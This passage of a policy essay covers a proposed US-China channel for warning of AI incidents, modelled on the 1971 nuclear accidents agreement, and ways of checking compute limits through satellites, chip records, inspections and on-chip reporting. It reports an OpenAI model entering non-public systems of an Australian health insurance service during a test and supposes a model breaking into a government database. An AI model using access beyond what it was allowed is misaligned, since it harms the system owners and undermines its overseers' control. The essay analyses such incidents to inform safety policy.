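An American company's model could break into a Chinese government database during a test. EconoTimes reports a similar incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

A warning to China would have to pass through four steps:

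| Step | What would have to happen | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company notices the break-in and tells the American government | No duty on companies to report for this purpose |
| Threshold | Officials decide whether it is serious enough to pass on | The word "serious", without a definition |
| Message | An American office tells a Chinese one which model was involved, what it did and whether it is still running | That the channel will be direct, but not who will staff it |
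| Response | China blocks the model, asks for evidence and holds off any retaliation | Nothing |

The Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that Bessent wants a shared understanding of risks such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. He also referred to an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and blamed OpenAI's management for it. These examples are a start on a list of reportable incidents, but they don't specify how much damage an agent would have to do before an incident had to be reported.

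It is hard to decide which incidents should trigger a warning. If every unauthorised login counted, officials would soon ignore the messages. If only deaths or destroyed equipment counted, the database break-in would go unreported, even though Chinese officials might take it for espionage. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack, because the two have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no common understanding of how to respond.

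#### What a warning is worth

A simple calculation shows why detection matters so much. Suppose Chinese officials see the break-in and think there is a 30 percent chance that it was a deliberate attack. They expect the United States to report 90 percent of accidents. They also expect a deliberate attacker to lie and report an accident half the time. If a message arrives, they should lower their estimate to about 19 percent:

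(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.19.

If no message arrives, they should raise it to about 68 percent. An accident the company failed to notice would then look much more like an attack than it would have without the channel.

Now suppose companies notice only half of their accidents in time. A message is then as likely after an attack as after an accident, so Chinese officials should keep their estimate at 30 percent whether or not they receive one, and the channel is useless to them. Including detailed records of what the model did would help, because an attacker would find those harder to fake than an apology. A domestic law requiring developers to report serious incidents quickly would also make the channel more valuable, even though China would have no part in writing the law.

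#### The nuclear accidents agreement of 1971

The United States and the Soviet Union settled most of these steps for nuclear weapons in their 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. They would use the hotline they had set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, for urgent messages.

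The agreement had a threshold, a means of communication and a duty to act. It also required each country to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory toward the other. In an AI version, each government could notify the other before a developer tested powerful hacking agents on the live internet.

The AI channel will need more work on detection than its nuclear predecessor did in 1971. Armed forces kept count of their warheads, and a nuclear explosion is hard to miss. But AI models mostly belong to companies, and a copy of one can operate from rented servers in a third country without anyone knowing who started it. The two governments could start by exchanging test messages and holding a drill for a fictional accident, which would at least show whether each side responds.

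### Chinese views on a slowdown

Both countries would give up far more by agreeing to slow AI development than by agreeing to an incident channel. ThePrint reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for "pacing the frontier" to manage the risks. Bessent has said that the labs are free to slow down whenever they like, which leaves the decision to the companies.

Official Chinese statements support human control and joint work on risks but contain no offer to slow down. In Washington in September, Xi said the two countries should develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent the misuse of AI, Sputnik's Chinese service reported. In November, a China Daily editorial argued that cooperation should come first and competition should have limits. It accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI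 while restricting technology exports to China.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. The concern is reasonable, since China has few frontier developers and would suffer from an American accident. Scholars at Tsinghua University have favoured narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on testing and rehearsals of AI emergencies, over a sweeping agreement, which they consider unrealistic.

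Whether China would gain from a slowdown depends on how the slowdown is designed. Suppose the best American model has a capability of 100 and the best Chinese model has 80. If both countries promised to stop where they were, China would accept a permanent gap of 20, and its leaders would have good reason to see the plan as another form of containment. If they agreed that nobody would go above 100, the United States would have to stop at once while China could keep going until it caught up, which American leaders would probably see as a gift to China.

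Xi risks little by calling for safety while the United States leads in AI and opposes binding rules. His calls are therefore weak evidence that China would accept a limit if the United States offered one. The United States could find out by making an offer, and would give up little by doing so.

### What each side could check

A limit on AI development would probably apply to compute, because chips are easier to count than ideas. The two governments could combine four methods:

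| Method | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting data centres from satellites | Large sites and roughly how much power they use | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Chip records | How many chips a factory made and who first bought them | Smuggled chips and false records |
| Inspections | The chips installed at a site, and its operating records | Sites that nobody declared |
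| On-chip reporting | A chip's location or the work it has done | Chips without the device, or with one that someone has altered |

#### Data centres and chip records

Either country can use satellites to look for large data centres in the other without its permission. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. But if a state spread the same chips over 20 ordinary buildings, each would need only 7 megawatts and would look from above like many other industrial sites. Training one model across all 20 would be slower but still possible.

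Chip records could fill some of this gap. Nearly all American AI chips come from a few designers and TSMC, so the sellers could account for most of them. Chinese records would be less complete. ChinaTalk's central estimates imply that smuggled chips supply about 16 percent of the compute Chinese companies can use. To account for all its chips, China would have to identify the smuggled ones, and the United States could use that information to arrest the smugglers.

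#### Inspections and reporting by the chips themselves

An on-chip device could confirm a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server and cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. This would help the United States detect smuggling, but it would not show whether the chip was training a dangerous model or recommending films.

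In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check AI training itself. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model held in its memory. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would keep enough information about its training runs to explain the records to them. The developer would not have to publish its models or data.

The sample of chips that inspectors check can be small. Suppose a country declares 1 million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that at least one was used in the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If the country used undeclared chips instead, the chance would be zero. A country equally likely to use either kind would face a 48 percent chance of detection, well above the 22 percent that was enough to sustain cooperation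 in the earlier repeated-game example.

Hidden chips are therefore the main weakness in checking an agreement. Outsiders' counts can be very uncertain. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the compute smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest. Running at a typical 40 percent of their maximum speed, 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, more than ten times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

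A fixed limit on compute also allows more capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell to a third of the previous year's level each year, then after two years a permitted run could produce a model that would have needed nine times the limit when the countries signed. The countries would have to negotiate a lower limit regularly.

### Why the weaker side may fear inspection more

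Inspection can expose weakness as well as cheating. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their military sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected the idea as spying. Over the next few years many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Aerial inspection would have revealed that it was behind in both.

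Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring close enough to show whether a state is complying may also show a rival how to attack it. States therefore reject some agreements that would leave both sides better off.

China has several reasons to worry about AI inspections. An inspector who saw how much foreign memory Huawei had left could tell Washington when a tighter export control would hurt most. An attacker could also use a list of data centres to choose targets. Destroying 500,000 H100 equivalents would eliminate about 18 percent of the compute Chinese companies can use, while the same loss would be only about 3 percent of the compute in the rest of the world.

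Because American companies design most of the chips that would carry the devices, on-chip reporting would add another worry, that a device reporting to a foreign inspector could also take orders from a foreign government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after calls in the United States for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

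American companies have better models than Chinese companies, so a Chinese inspector who learned their training methods could save China years of work. American officials might accept a count of their chips more readily than an examination of what the chips do. Chinese officials might prefer the examination, because their developers have more to fear from an exact count and fewer advanced methods to hide.

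An agreement could reduce both fears by limiting what inspectors learn. A device could report only whether a training run had crossed the agreed limit, as in the sealed test of a model, and inspectors from a third country might collect the reports. A report that no run had crossed the limit would still mean little unless China had declared enough of its chips.
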